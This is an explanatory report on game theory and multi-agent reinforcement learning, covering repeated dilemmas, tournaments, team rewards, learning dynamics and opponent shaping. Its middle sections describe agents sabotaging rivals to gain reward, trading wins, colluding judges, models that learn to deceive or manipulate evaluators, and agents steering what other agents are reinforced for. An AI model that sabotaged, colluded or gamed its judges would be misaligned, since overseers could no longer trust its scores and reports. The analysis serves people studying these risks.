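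As the table shows, defecting before the last round only loses points against a partner with fixed weights that always plays tit-for-tat. Cooperation unravels further only if the partner has already learned to defect at the end, and each additional step gains 2 points out of about 30. Noise in the learning signal could easily hide a difference that small, so the unravelling might stop partway or never start. Experiments on language models found similar results with fixed and random run lengths, which would be surprising if backward induction were driving the behaviour.

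### An uncertain end and the folk theorem

Now let the program decide after every round, with probability w, whether there will be another. Suppose that both agents cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for the rest of the run. An agent that keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)

and an agent that defects now expects

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

The first is at least as large as the second when

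w ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the defector's immediate gain, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and the payoff for being punished. At w = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. A run then lasts ten rounds on average, as long as the fixed game, but permanent cooperation is now an equilibrium.

Milder punishments sustain cooperation only if the game is expected to last longer. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation. It earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and then 3, so cooperation holds only if w is at least 2/3.

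The threshold of 0.5 applies to w, the chance of another round, when the final score is a plain sum of undiscounted rewards. If the training algorithm discounts rewards by γ per round, γw must reach 0.5 instead.

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If the game is likely enough to continue, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than it would under permanent punishment, which in this game is 1 point per round. The payoffs can be equal or lopsided. For example, Alice might defect in every second round while Bob cooperates, with both cooperating in the other rounds. Alice then averages 4 points per round and Bob 1.5. If both respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting permanently, neither gains by departing from it at w = 0.9, even though Alice is exploiting Bob. A random end therefore makes cooperation possible but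 doesn't guarantee it, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

Language-model runs also have a maximum length, because a transcript can't grow forever. If the agents know that round 100 is the last possible one, backward induction applies again, even though with w = 0.9 only about 3 runs in 100,000 get that far. The argument is fragile because it requires *common knowledge* of the last round, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

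### Cooperation from doubt about the other player

Kreps and colleagues found another way cooperation can arise, even when everyone knows the number of rounds. They were responding to experiments in which people cooperated for much of the game and earned more than they would have in equilibrium.

In their main model, Bob thinks there is a small probability q that Alice can play only tit-for-tat. Otherwise Alice is selfish and can play any strategy. If Alice ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Bob knows that Alice is selfish. By backward induction, both then defect until the end. A selfish Alice therefore imitates tit-for-tat to protect its reputation while enough rounds remain. Bob cooperates too, because for most of the game both kinds of Alice would reward cooperation.

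Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. Setting aside equilibria in which the players could both do better, the limit for a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 works out as

rounds at the end that may contain defection = 3 + 6 ÷ q

With q = 0.1, the formula gives 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the players cooperate for at least the first 937. In a game of ten rounds, the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation. Kreps and colleagues call their limits loose. For example, if Bob were certain that Alice plays tit-for-tat, the formula would give 9 rounds, although he would gain only by defecting in the last round.

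The outcome depends on what the players are unsure about. If Bob suspects that Alice enjoys mutual cooperation, but Bob's own selfishness is common knowledge, both players still defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they may cooperate until near the end, or they may not, because each cooperates only if it expects the other to.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and found that it seemed to predict their behaviour well. Applying it to language models takes an additional assumption, because the reputation model concerns players who reason about each other within a game, whereas training can make a language model defect in the last round without such reasoning. Still, a language model that has met many cooperative partners has some reason to treat a new one as cooperative, and a few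 partners that reliably reciprocate during training could give it that reason.

### Rank rewards, sabotage and traded wins

Economists have studied pay by rank since at least *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979). In its model, each of two workers invests in skill, output equals skill plus luck, and the worker with the higher output gets the larger prize. The gap between the prizes motivates the workers. If one more unit of skill raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, a gap of 20 makes that unit worth 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as if the employer paid 1 per unit of output. If luck matters more and the unit adds only 2.5 points, the gap has to be 40 to give the same incentive. For workers who do not mind risk, the right gap leads to the same efficient investment as payment by output.

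The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so lowering the rival's output by one unit helps as much as raising one's own by one unit. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers can affect only their own output and can't communicate or collude while they invest. Agents in a shared environment can often sabotage each other, communicate and collude. If two coding agents compete to pass the most tests and can edit each other's files, breaking a rival's function may well be easier than repairing one's own, and the winner's reward is the same either way.

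The one clear use of competition is to filter out luck that affects everyone. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that rewards based on rank beat separate contracts if the shared luck varies enough, but do worse if there is none. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1981) concludes that "Competition per se is worthless" and that relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information.

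GRPO already extracts some of this information, because comparing runs of the same task removes the task's difficulty from the score. The runs are normally isolated, so they cannot harm one another. If that isolation failed, the comparison would work like a tournament. Suppose four runs would all have succeeded, giving each an advantage of zero. If the agent in one run makes the other three fail, the scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The saboteur's advantage is then (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73. The update would reinforce the sabotage, even though the saboteur's own score had not changed.

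Rank rewards also give agents a reason to trade wins. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 1 can each expect 0.5 on average, whether they try hard or take turns winning. If effort lowers their reward, for example through a penalty for long answers, both do better by taking turns. Two players can also gain by colluding against a third, even without such a penalty. Three equal players each win a third of the time, but two that combine their points in favor of one of them might win every contest and get half the wins each.

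An end-of-run reward makes such a bargain difficult to keep. If each run contains one contest, the agent that gives up its chance scores 0, and the update makes that sacrifice less likely in future runs. If a run contains two contests, Alice could throw the first in return for Bob throwing the second. But once Bob has won the first, he has no selfish reason to throw the second, so Alice has no selfish reason to agree. The same backward induction undermines cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it helps the designer. Win-trading is more plausible when a run contains many contests and the agents don't know which is the last.

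### Team rewards and free-riding

The classic problem in a team is that one member makes the effort but all members share the benefit. Suppose that Alice and Bob can each do a piece of work that adds 4 to the team's output but takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 3. If they split the output equally, each gets back only 2 from their own work, so neither does it.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out Holmstrom's proof that a rule that always divides the whole output among the team's members cannot sustain efficient effort, however it sets the shares. The employer sees only the total output and can't tell who shirked when it falls, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each member. In a team of n members, total pay would have to fall by about n times the lost output, but a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut it only by the amount lost.

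The remedy is to let the team's total pay fall below the value of its output. If the team produces the full 8, each member gets 3.5; otherwise neither gets anything. When one member works, the other nets 0.5 by working and nothing by shirking. Someone outside the team has to run the scheme, and Holmstrom (1982) presents this as a new role for the employer. Both members working is then an equilibrium, but so is both shirking, because a member who expects the other to shirk would lose 3 by working.

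The training program can give every agent the full team score, because reward, unlike money, doesn't have to be divided. Each agent then receives the whole benefit of its work, 4 in the example, which is more than the 3 it loses through effort. A language model's reward also subtracts nothing for effort unless the designer adds a penalty. Without one, even dividing the score does no harm, since half of a higher score is still more than half of a lower one.

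In practice, work for the team sometimes lowers an agent's own reward, for instance when each agent is penalized for the tokens it uses or scored separately on a side task. Suppose two agents share a team score, and checking the code adds 0.2 to it but subtracts 0.05 from the reward of any agent that does the check. A second check adds nothing. Both agents want the code checked, but each prefers that the other do it. If they cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each checks with probability 0.75, so nobody checks in one run out of 16.

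Noise in the team score can produce behaviour that looks like free-riding. If 100 agents make independent and equally variable contributions that add up to the score, each accounts for 1 percent of the score's variation. The update for one agent then mostly reflects what the other 99 did. That agent may stay careless because the effect of its own care is hard to detect in training, not because carelessness earns more reward. More runs or better credit assignment would correct this, but they would not correct true free-riding and might make agents learn it sooner.

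### Judges that earn by agreeing

A judge whose reward depends on agreement has reason to approve everything. If a reviewer shares that reward with the programmer, the programmer has no reason to write good code. If two judges are rewarded for agreeing with each other, honest judgement is one equilibrium and automatic approval is another. Automatic approval leaves both judges better off if reading the code takes any effort.

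An outside check can restore the incentive to reject bad work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a judge earns 1 for approving and 0 for rejecting, and the program audits one approval in ten and always recognises bad work. The judge gains by rejecting bad work only if the penalty for approving it is more than 10.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. This shows that a model can learn to game a judge, but not that a judge learns to go along with it, because the simulated users weren't learning alongside the model. There is separate evidence of collusion over verification between models with fixed weights.

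In *Decentralization and Collusion*, Baliga and Sjöström (1998) studied a human version of the problem, in which agents work on a project one after another, know things their employer does not, and can collude. They found that how the gains are divided among the agents becomes an important tool for the employer. In the programming example, this suggests giving the reviewer a reward that does not rise when the programmer succeeds.

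### Could agents choose what training reinforces?

All of these predictions assume that agents respond to the reward and do not try to influence how training changes other agents. *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement* (Khoriaty and Riché, 2026) drops that assumption, in an argument labelled "Conceptual and speculative". In a shared environment, one agent's help can decide whether another succeeds. An agent that helped only when it liked the other's behaviour would influence which behaviour earned rewards, and training would then reinforce that behaviour. The paper calls this *social sanction gaming*.

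The arithmetic holds in a simple case. Suppose Bob writes code comments in capital letters in half of its runs, and Alice's help raises Bob's chance of success from 50% to 70%. If Alice helps only when it sees capitals, runs with capitals succeed more often, and the training update makes capitals more likely. If Alice helps in every run, or at random, capitals gain no advantage on average.

Khoriaty and Riché argue that the tactic may reduce the helper's reward only slightly, so that training would hardly discourage it, though they add that this depends on how the rewards are set up. Under a shared team score, the tactic should reduce the helper's reward substantially. Each time Alice holds back, its own chance of success also falls from 70% to 50%, and the update trains it to help everyone. Under separate scores, holding back doesn't affect Alice's reward, so training neither strengthens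 nor weakens the habit. Under rank rewards, helping a rival lowers Alice's reward and hurting one raises it, so training could reinforce harm to rivals even if Alice has no wish to influence what they learn.

The argument also requires an agent to have a preference about how other agents behave, one strong and consistent enough to show up across many runs. The agent must recognise the behaviour in time to act on it, and its help must make a real difference to the score. Copies of one model would probably share preferences, which makes consistency easier. But if they also share weights, each update changes the helper along with the agent it helped, so the preference may not survive.

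Competition gives agents a simpler motive for interfering with each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) point out that agents competing for rewards may benefit themselves in ways that harm the group, as when marketing agents post misleading content to win engagement. A competing agent might withhold help from its rivals without caring what they learn, and this would change which runs earn rewards.

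## How learning moves towards stable patterns: the mathematics of attractors

If a game has several Nash equilibria, the starting point partly determines which one training reaches. In some other games, learners circle an equilibrium and never settle on it.

### The slide to defection in a single round

Suppose Alice cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Alice's expected payoff is

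V = 3pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of V in p, which is what gradient learning follows, is

3q − 5q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q)

This is negative for every q, so each update lowers Alice's probability of cooperating, whatever Bob does. The same holds for Bob.

Suppose both agents start at 50%, each with a single weight θ and a step size of 1, as in the earlier programming example. The slope of Alice's payoff in θ is p(1 − p) × −(1 + q) = −0.375, and the update lowers p from 50% to 41%. If only Alice had changed, its payoff would have risen from 2.25 to 2.39. But Bob makes the same update, so both get 2.06. Each agent keeps improving its reply to the other's previous policy, and their payoffs keep falling until both defect and get 1. In this game, learning does end at the equilibrium, mutual defection, which is the only attractor. Its basin contains every starting point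 at which both agents sometimes defect.

### Two attractors in ten rounds

Now let the agents play ten rounds and choose between only two strategies, tit-for-tat and constant defection. A run gives the player in the left column these totals:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so there are two equilibria. *Replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, can show which one a population reaches. In a large population where everyone plays everyone, the share x of a strategy changes at the rate

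rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff in the population)

The bracket resembles the advantage in policy-gradient training, which also compares a result with an average. If x is the share of tit-for-tat, then

- tit-for-tat earns 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x;
- constant defection earns 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x;
- the difference is 17x − 1.

The share of tit-for-tat therefore grows when it is above 1/17, or about 5.9%, and shrinks when it is below. The basin of cooperation covers 16/17 of the possible starting shares. If x is instead the probability that a single agent chooses tit-for-tat for a whole run, a policy-gradient learner that plays a copy of itself has the same threshold but moves at a different speed.

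With n rounds, the threshold is 1 ÷ (2n − 3), which is 1/5 for four rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reaches a similar result for strategies that play a sequence of moves and then repeat the last one forever. As the sequences get longer, the relative size of defection's basin shrinks to zero.

Chance can also carry a population across the threshold. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, studied a single tit-for-tat player among defectors. In a large but finite population where payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, selection favours tit-for-tat taking over if the threshold is below one third. The threshold in the ten-round game is far lower than that.

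Exploration could have a similar effect in training. If both agents had to play tit-for-tat in at least 10% of their runs and defected in nearly all the others, tit-for-tat would earn an average of 11.1 and defection 10.4, so constant defection would no longer be stable. But if only Alice explores and Bob always defects, tit-for-tat earns her 9 instead of the 10 she would get by defecting, and she learns to drop it. Exploring with random moves doesn't help either, because an agent that tosses a coin in every round does not respond to what its partner did. Cooperating with it earns nothing in later rounds, so the update favours defection, as in the one-shot game.

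A language model starts from the habits its earlier training left, so two models could fall into different basins under the same reward. But Piche and colleagues found that several families of models all became greedy under naive multi-agent training. The two-strategy calculation is probably too optimistic about cooperation.

### How a cooperative state erodes

The calculation leaves out late defectors. An agent that defects only in round ten earns more than tit-for-tat does, by 2 points against a tit-for-tat player and by 1 point against another late defector (28 instead of 27). Late defectors therefore displace tit-for-tat, and, by the unravelling argument, earlier defectors can then displace them.

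Whether this happens depends on which strategies are available. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Lindgren and Verendel (2013) note that a population with only three strategies, which stop cooperating after zero, five or ten rounds, has three equilibria. With the payoffs used here, a player facing a ten-round cooperator who switches from ten cooperative rounds to five lowers their own total from 30 to 24. Cooperation is stable there only because no available strategy defects slightly earlier. Lindgren and Verendel call such extra equilibria an artefact of the selection of strategies. They also cite proofs that replicator dynamics eliminates all cooperation when it starts from a mixed population, by Nachbar for two rounds and by Cressman for any fixed number of rounds.

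Learning can take a very long time to reach an attractor. Nachbar's simulations in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* show that populations can "pseudo converge", keeping some cooperation for long periods before they lose it. Training runs stop after a limited number of updates, so a developer could easily mistake such a plateau for an attractor.

Human cooperation seems to unravel only partway. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, then stabilised after about a week. About 40% of the players kept cooperating even when this substantially reduced their payoffs, and a learning model predicted that a large enough minority of such players could halt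 the unravelling permanently. In AI training, partners with fixed weights could play this role, but partners that learn probably could not, because their updates would also reinforce earlier defection.

Defection is not always the end either. Lindgren and Verendel added two kinds of strategy:

- A *Convincer* cooperates in the first two rounds, whatever the other player does.
- A *Follower* defects in the first round but cooperates from the second if the other player began by cooperating.

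Among defectors, a Follower earns the same as everyone else, so random variation can make Followers common. A Convincer that meets a Follower can then earn 27 points, where constant defection would earn 10. Cooperation spreads, late defectors exploit it, and the population returns to defection. Lindgren and Verendel found such cycles over a large range of payoffs, even with very little mutation, although every Nash equilibrium of the game involves only defection.

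Excessive kindness can also undermine cooperation. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how kinder strategies can invade a population of tit-for-tat players and eventually let defectors in. For example, a player that always cooperates earns 30 points in such a population, the same as everyone else, so unconditional cooperators can multiply by chance. A defector gets 50 points from each of them and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, a defector earns more than 30 on average. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows more generally that some sequence of mutants can destabilise any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

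### Cycles, and why a pool of past opponents damps them

In zero-sum games, learners can cycle without any mutation. Suppose a model plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, and starts by playing rock 50%, paper 25% and scissors 25% of the time. Paper then scores an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the model shifts towards paper. Once paper is common, scissors scores best, and once scissors is common, rock does.

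Under replicator dynamics, the probabilities never settle down. The average payoffs of the three moves always add up to zero, so the product of their probabilities never changes. Here the product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/32, but at the equilibrium, where each probability is one third, it is 1/27. The model can therefore never reach the equilibrium.

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves that, from almost any starting point, replicator dynamics in a zero-sum game keeps returning close to where it began if some equilibrium uses all the moves. If none does, the moves that appear in no equilibrium die out. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves the same recurrence for a broad family of learning rules, even if the two players use different ones. Both theorems assume that learning is continuous.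 When a program learns in steps of finite size, the cycles can grow. For instance, if it multiplies each probability by a factor that rises exponentially with the move's payoff and then rescales, the product of the probabilities shrinks with each update, and play spirals outwards towards predictable moves.

In such a cycle, each new version of a model can beat the previous one without getting any better overall. The average over all versions does improve, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the time average of play approaches the equilibrium even while the current strategies keep circling. This is the theoretical case for training against a pool of past opponents. If the latest Bob mostly plays rock, Alice learns to play paper. If Alice instead meets past versions of Bob from a complete cycle, it faces roughly equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors, and no move has an advantage.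 In a pool of 100 versions, one new version changes the mix by only about 1%, so the direction of learning changes slowly. *Fictitious play*, a classic procedure in game theory, uses the same idea by having each player respond to the average of the other's past moves.

The theorem applies to the average, so the safest player to deploy is a version drawn at random from the history rather than the latest one. The theorem also doesn't estimate how well a pool would damp cycles between language models. Pools don't solve social dilemmas either. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the slope −(1 + q) is negative against every past opponent, and therefore against any mixture of them.

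No practical learning rule is known to reach an equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games, no learning process can converge to the Nash equilibria in a certain strict sense. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that this result is narrow, because its proof uses a game with payoffs that coincide in an unusual way and relies on an especially strong definition of convergence. Under a weaker definition, even a trivial rule works: pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But finding that equilibrium can take an impractical amount of computation. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has a similar problem.

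### Opponent shaping

Unlike naive training, *opponent shaping* takes account of how an agent's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, derived in a few steps. Let V_A and V_B be the expected payoffs of Alice and Bob, and θ_A and θ_B their weights, with one weight each for simplicity. A naive Alice climbs the slope of V_A in θ_A. A LOLA Alice assumes that Bob is about to make a naive update with step size η:

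Bob's expected change = η × ∂V_B/∂θ_B

Alice's payoff after that change is approximately

V_A + Bob's expected change × ∂V_A/∂θ_B

Alice then follows the slope of this expression in θ_A. Foerster and colleagues treat the last factor as a constant, which gives

LOLA slope = ∂V_A/∂θ_A + η × ∂V_A/∂θ_B × ∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B

The first term is the naive slope. The extra term multiplies how much a change in Bob would help Alice by how much Alice can alter the direction in which Bob learns.

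In the ten-round game, each agent's weight is its probability of choosing tit-for-tat over constant defection. Suppose both start at 5%, just below the 1/17 threshold. The naive slope is 17 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.15, so naive learners learn to defect. Alice's payoff rises with Bob's weight at a rate of 4 + 17 × 0.05 = 4.85, and Bob's slope rises with Alice's weight at a rate of 17. With η = 0.01, the extra term is 0.01 × 4.85 × 17 = 0.82, so the LOLA slope is +0.67. Alice now learns to reciprocate because this teaches Bob to do the same. If both use LOLA, the threshold falls from 5.9% to 1.6%.

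In the one-shot game, the extra term works against cooperation. Bob gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so he learns to defect faster when Alice cooperates more. Shaping leads to cooperation only when agents can respond to each other's earlier moves.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They trained 50 pairs of each kind, using exact slopes:

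| | Play consistent with tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | 81.0% | −1.06 |

Judging by their reward, almost all the naive learners defected, even though cooperation was an equilibrium. This is probably because they started with random policies, which on average responded the same way to cooperation and defection. When LOLA estimated the slopes from sampled play, the share consistent with tit-for-tat fell to 66.4%.

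LOLA also damped cycles. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. When the learners used exact slopes, pairs of LOLA learners reached the equilibrium of random play 98.8% of the time, and pairs of naive learners never did.

The last factor in the extra term is a second derivative, which makes LOLA hard to compute for large models. With five probabilities per agent, there are 25 such derivatives. Two models with 4 billion weights each would have 16 billion billion. A program needn't store them all, because the update needs only their combined effect, but estimating that effect from sampled runs is noisy. LOLA also needs the opponent's weights. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins, LOLA agents with access to each other's weights took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with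 only about 60% when they had to infer the weights from the other's behaviour.

Another weakness of LOLA is that it assumes the other agent learns naively, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. This can lead to large losses in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. The one who swerves loses a little, but both lose 100 points if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −86 in this game.

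Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) avoids second derivatives by treating the opponent's learning as a larger game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for one complete run, after which the opponent updates its weights. The score is the total reward over 100 runs, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find policies that lead the opponent to learn behaviour that raises this score.

The strategy M-FOS learns depends on its opponent. Against a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner averaged −2.14, a worse score than it would get from constant mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the other agent cooperated, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents first against naive learners and then increasingly against each other, the agents settled close to tit-for-tat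 and averaged −1.01. Opponent shaping can therefore produce extortion or cooperation, depending largely on whether the opponent can also influence how the shaper learns. Advantage Alignment, a simpler shaping method, has made the approach practical for language models.

### Measuring attractors in real training runs

Replicator dynamics describes smooth averages, whereas real training is noisy. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the learners as a *coupled stochastic dynamical system*. The state of the system is the set of all agents' weights. Each agent's next weights depend on its current weights, on the play that all the agents' policies produce together, and on random noise. The researchers train the agents for a long time, discard the early part and examine the path that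 the weights follow, using four measurements:

- The *spread* shows how widely the weights vary in the long run. A small spread indicates a fixed point.
- The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast two nearly identical states move apart. A negative value indicates a fixed point, a value near zero a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive value chaos.
- The *correlation dimension* describes the shape of the path. It is 0 for a point and 1 for a loop, and a fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.
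- A *recurrence plot* marks every pair of times at which the weights were nearly the same. Regularly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle.

Most of the results come from small neural networks that estimate the value of each action. They played four simple games without memory of earlier rounds, as well as Simple Spread, in which three agents try to cover different landmarks without colliding. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone earns nothing. The averages over eight repetitions were:

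| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |
| Matching pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that learning settles at a stable fixed point in the prisoner's dilemma, cycles in matching pennies, and follows a *quasi-cycle*, an irregular oscillation sustained by noise, in Simple Spread. The contrast between the first two games agrees with the theory, but the numbers don't clearly separate the regimes. A dimension of 0.438 is almost halfway between that of a point (0) and that of a loop (1), and by their own criteria, the positive exponent in matching pennies would indicate chaos. The recurrence plots are stronger evidence that matching pennies produces a cycle.

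The method of exploration also affected where learning ended. When agents chose better-looking actions more often but still gave every action some chance, learning in the prisoner's dilemma mostly ended near mutual defection, as −(1 + q) predicts. When they usually took the best-looking action and occasionally a random one, learning ended at one of two fixed points. In that case the plotted weights are not probabilities, so they do not show whether either point is cooperative.

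In matching pennies, giving more weight to future rewards suppressed the cycles. Reducing random exploration to zero by the end of training produced a fixed point, while leaving a small amount produced cycles. Removing exploration does not necessarily help, since the weights can stop changing at a policy that a new opponent could easily exploit. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using the measurements to steer training towards stable behaviour, but have not tested this. They also note that the calculations become difficult for large systems and cannot yet predict which training design leads to which attractor.

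## Experiments with small neural networks: cooperation, defection and exploits

Long before anyone trained language models together, researchers ran the same kind of experiment on small programs. Most of these programs began with random behaviour, and they had no language or knowledge of how people share things or keep promises. Any cooperation or aggression they developed came from the game, the reward and the learning rule, which makes these experiments useful for isolating causes.

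Experiments with small neural networks are a poor guide to how a language model would end up behaving. A language model has been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and can suggest taking turns in its first message, whereas a small network can only find turn-taking by chance. If small networks fail to cooperate, it may be only because they never discovered that cooperation earns more reward.

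### Learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied *Q-learning*, a method that keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every move, the program adjusts one estimate:

new Q = old Q + step size × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

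All their learners found the best way to play against tit-for-tat. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30 points, while defecting once, accepting the retaliation and then cooperating again is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. The learner has to detect this small difference, and it can keep trying both options until its estimates settle because tit-for-tat never changes.

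Every learner had difficulty when its partner was learning too. Bob changes while Alice is learning, so her estimates describe how he used to play. The learners that did best remembered more rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer. Longer memory and longer exploration probably help only in combination. A round has four possible outcomes, so a table that covers the last three rounds has 64 rows, and the learner must visit each row many times.

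Later simulations suggest that the outcome for such pairs is partly predictable. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) paired Q-learners that remembered one round. It used a version of replicator dynamics with random noise to predict, from the game's parameters, when the learners would arrive at cooperative strategies that survive occasional mistakes. For very simple learners, then, the evolutionary model helps predict which attractor training reaches.

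### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, but in richer environments an agent has to learn how to cooperate or how to fight, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two simple video games to study this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent was a Q-learner that used a small neural network instead of a table, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

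In *Gathering*, two players collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed time. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by the *beam-use rate*, the number of shots divided by the time in which both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate did change with further training, it almost always rose.

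To check whether Gathering was a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues took peaceful agents from the rich environments and aggressive agents from the poor ones, and matched them against each other. Their average scores formed a two-by-two payoff table. When the table was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no time alone with them.

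In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there. Larger team rewards and a wider capture distance led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the skill each strategy requires, since aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable agent is better at whichever strategy takes more skill, so capability alone doesn't predict whether agents will cooperate. The beam-use rate is also an imperfect measure of aggression, because an agent too clumsy to aim may count as peaceful.

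Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time now and brings extra apples later, so patience makes the attack more attractive. In the folk theorem, by contrast, patience makes cooperation possible because players can punish defection later.

### Rewards for fairness

Other researchers tried to move agents out of defection by changing the reward. Two games for five agents became standard tests. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three others are close, a 0.5% chance if only one is, and no chance if the agents have stripped the area. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

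Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that economists use to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. For five agents, it is

adjusted reward = own reward − (α ÷ 4) × total amount by which others are ahead − (β ÷ 4) × total amount by which the agent is ahead of others

Hughes and colleagues compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose Alice has 8 points and the other four agents have 4 each. With both terms active, Alice's score becomes 8 − 0.0125 × 16 = 7.8, and each of the others' becomes 4 − 1.25 × 4 = −1. In the games, the program compares running totals in which older rewards count for less and less.

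The guilt term worked in Cleanup. In groups of five agents that all had it, two regularly cleaned the river while the others harvested. The envy term didn't help there, because fining a free-rider doesn't clean the river. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to stop the overharvesting, but its fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

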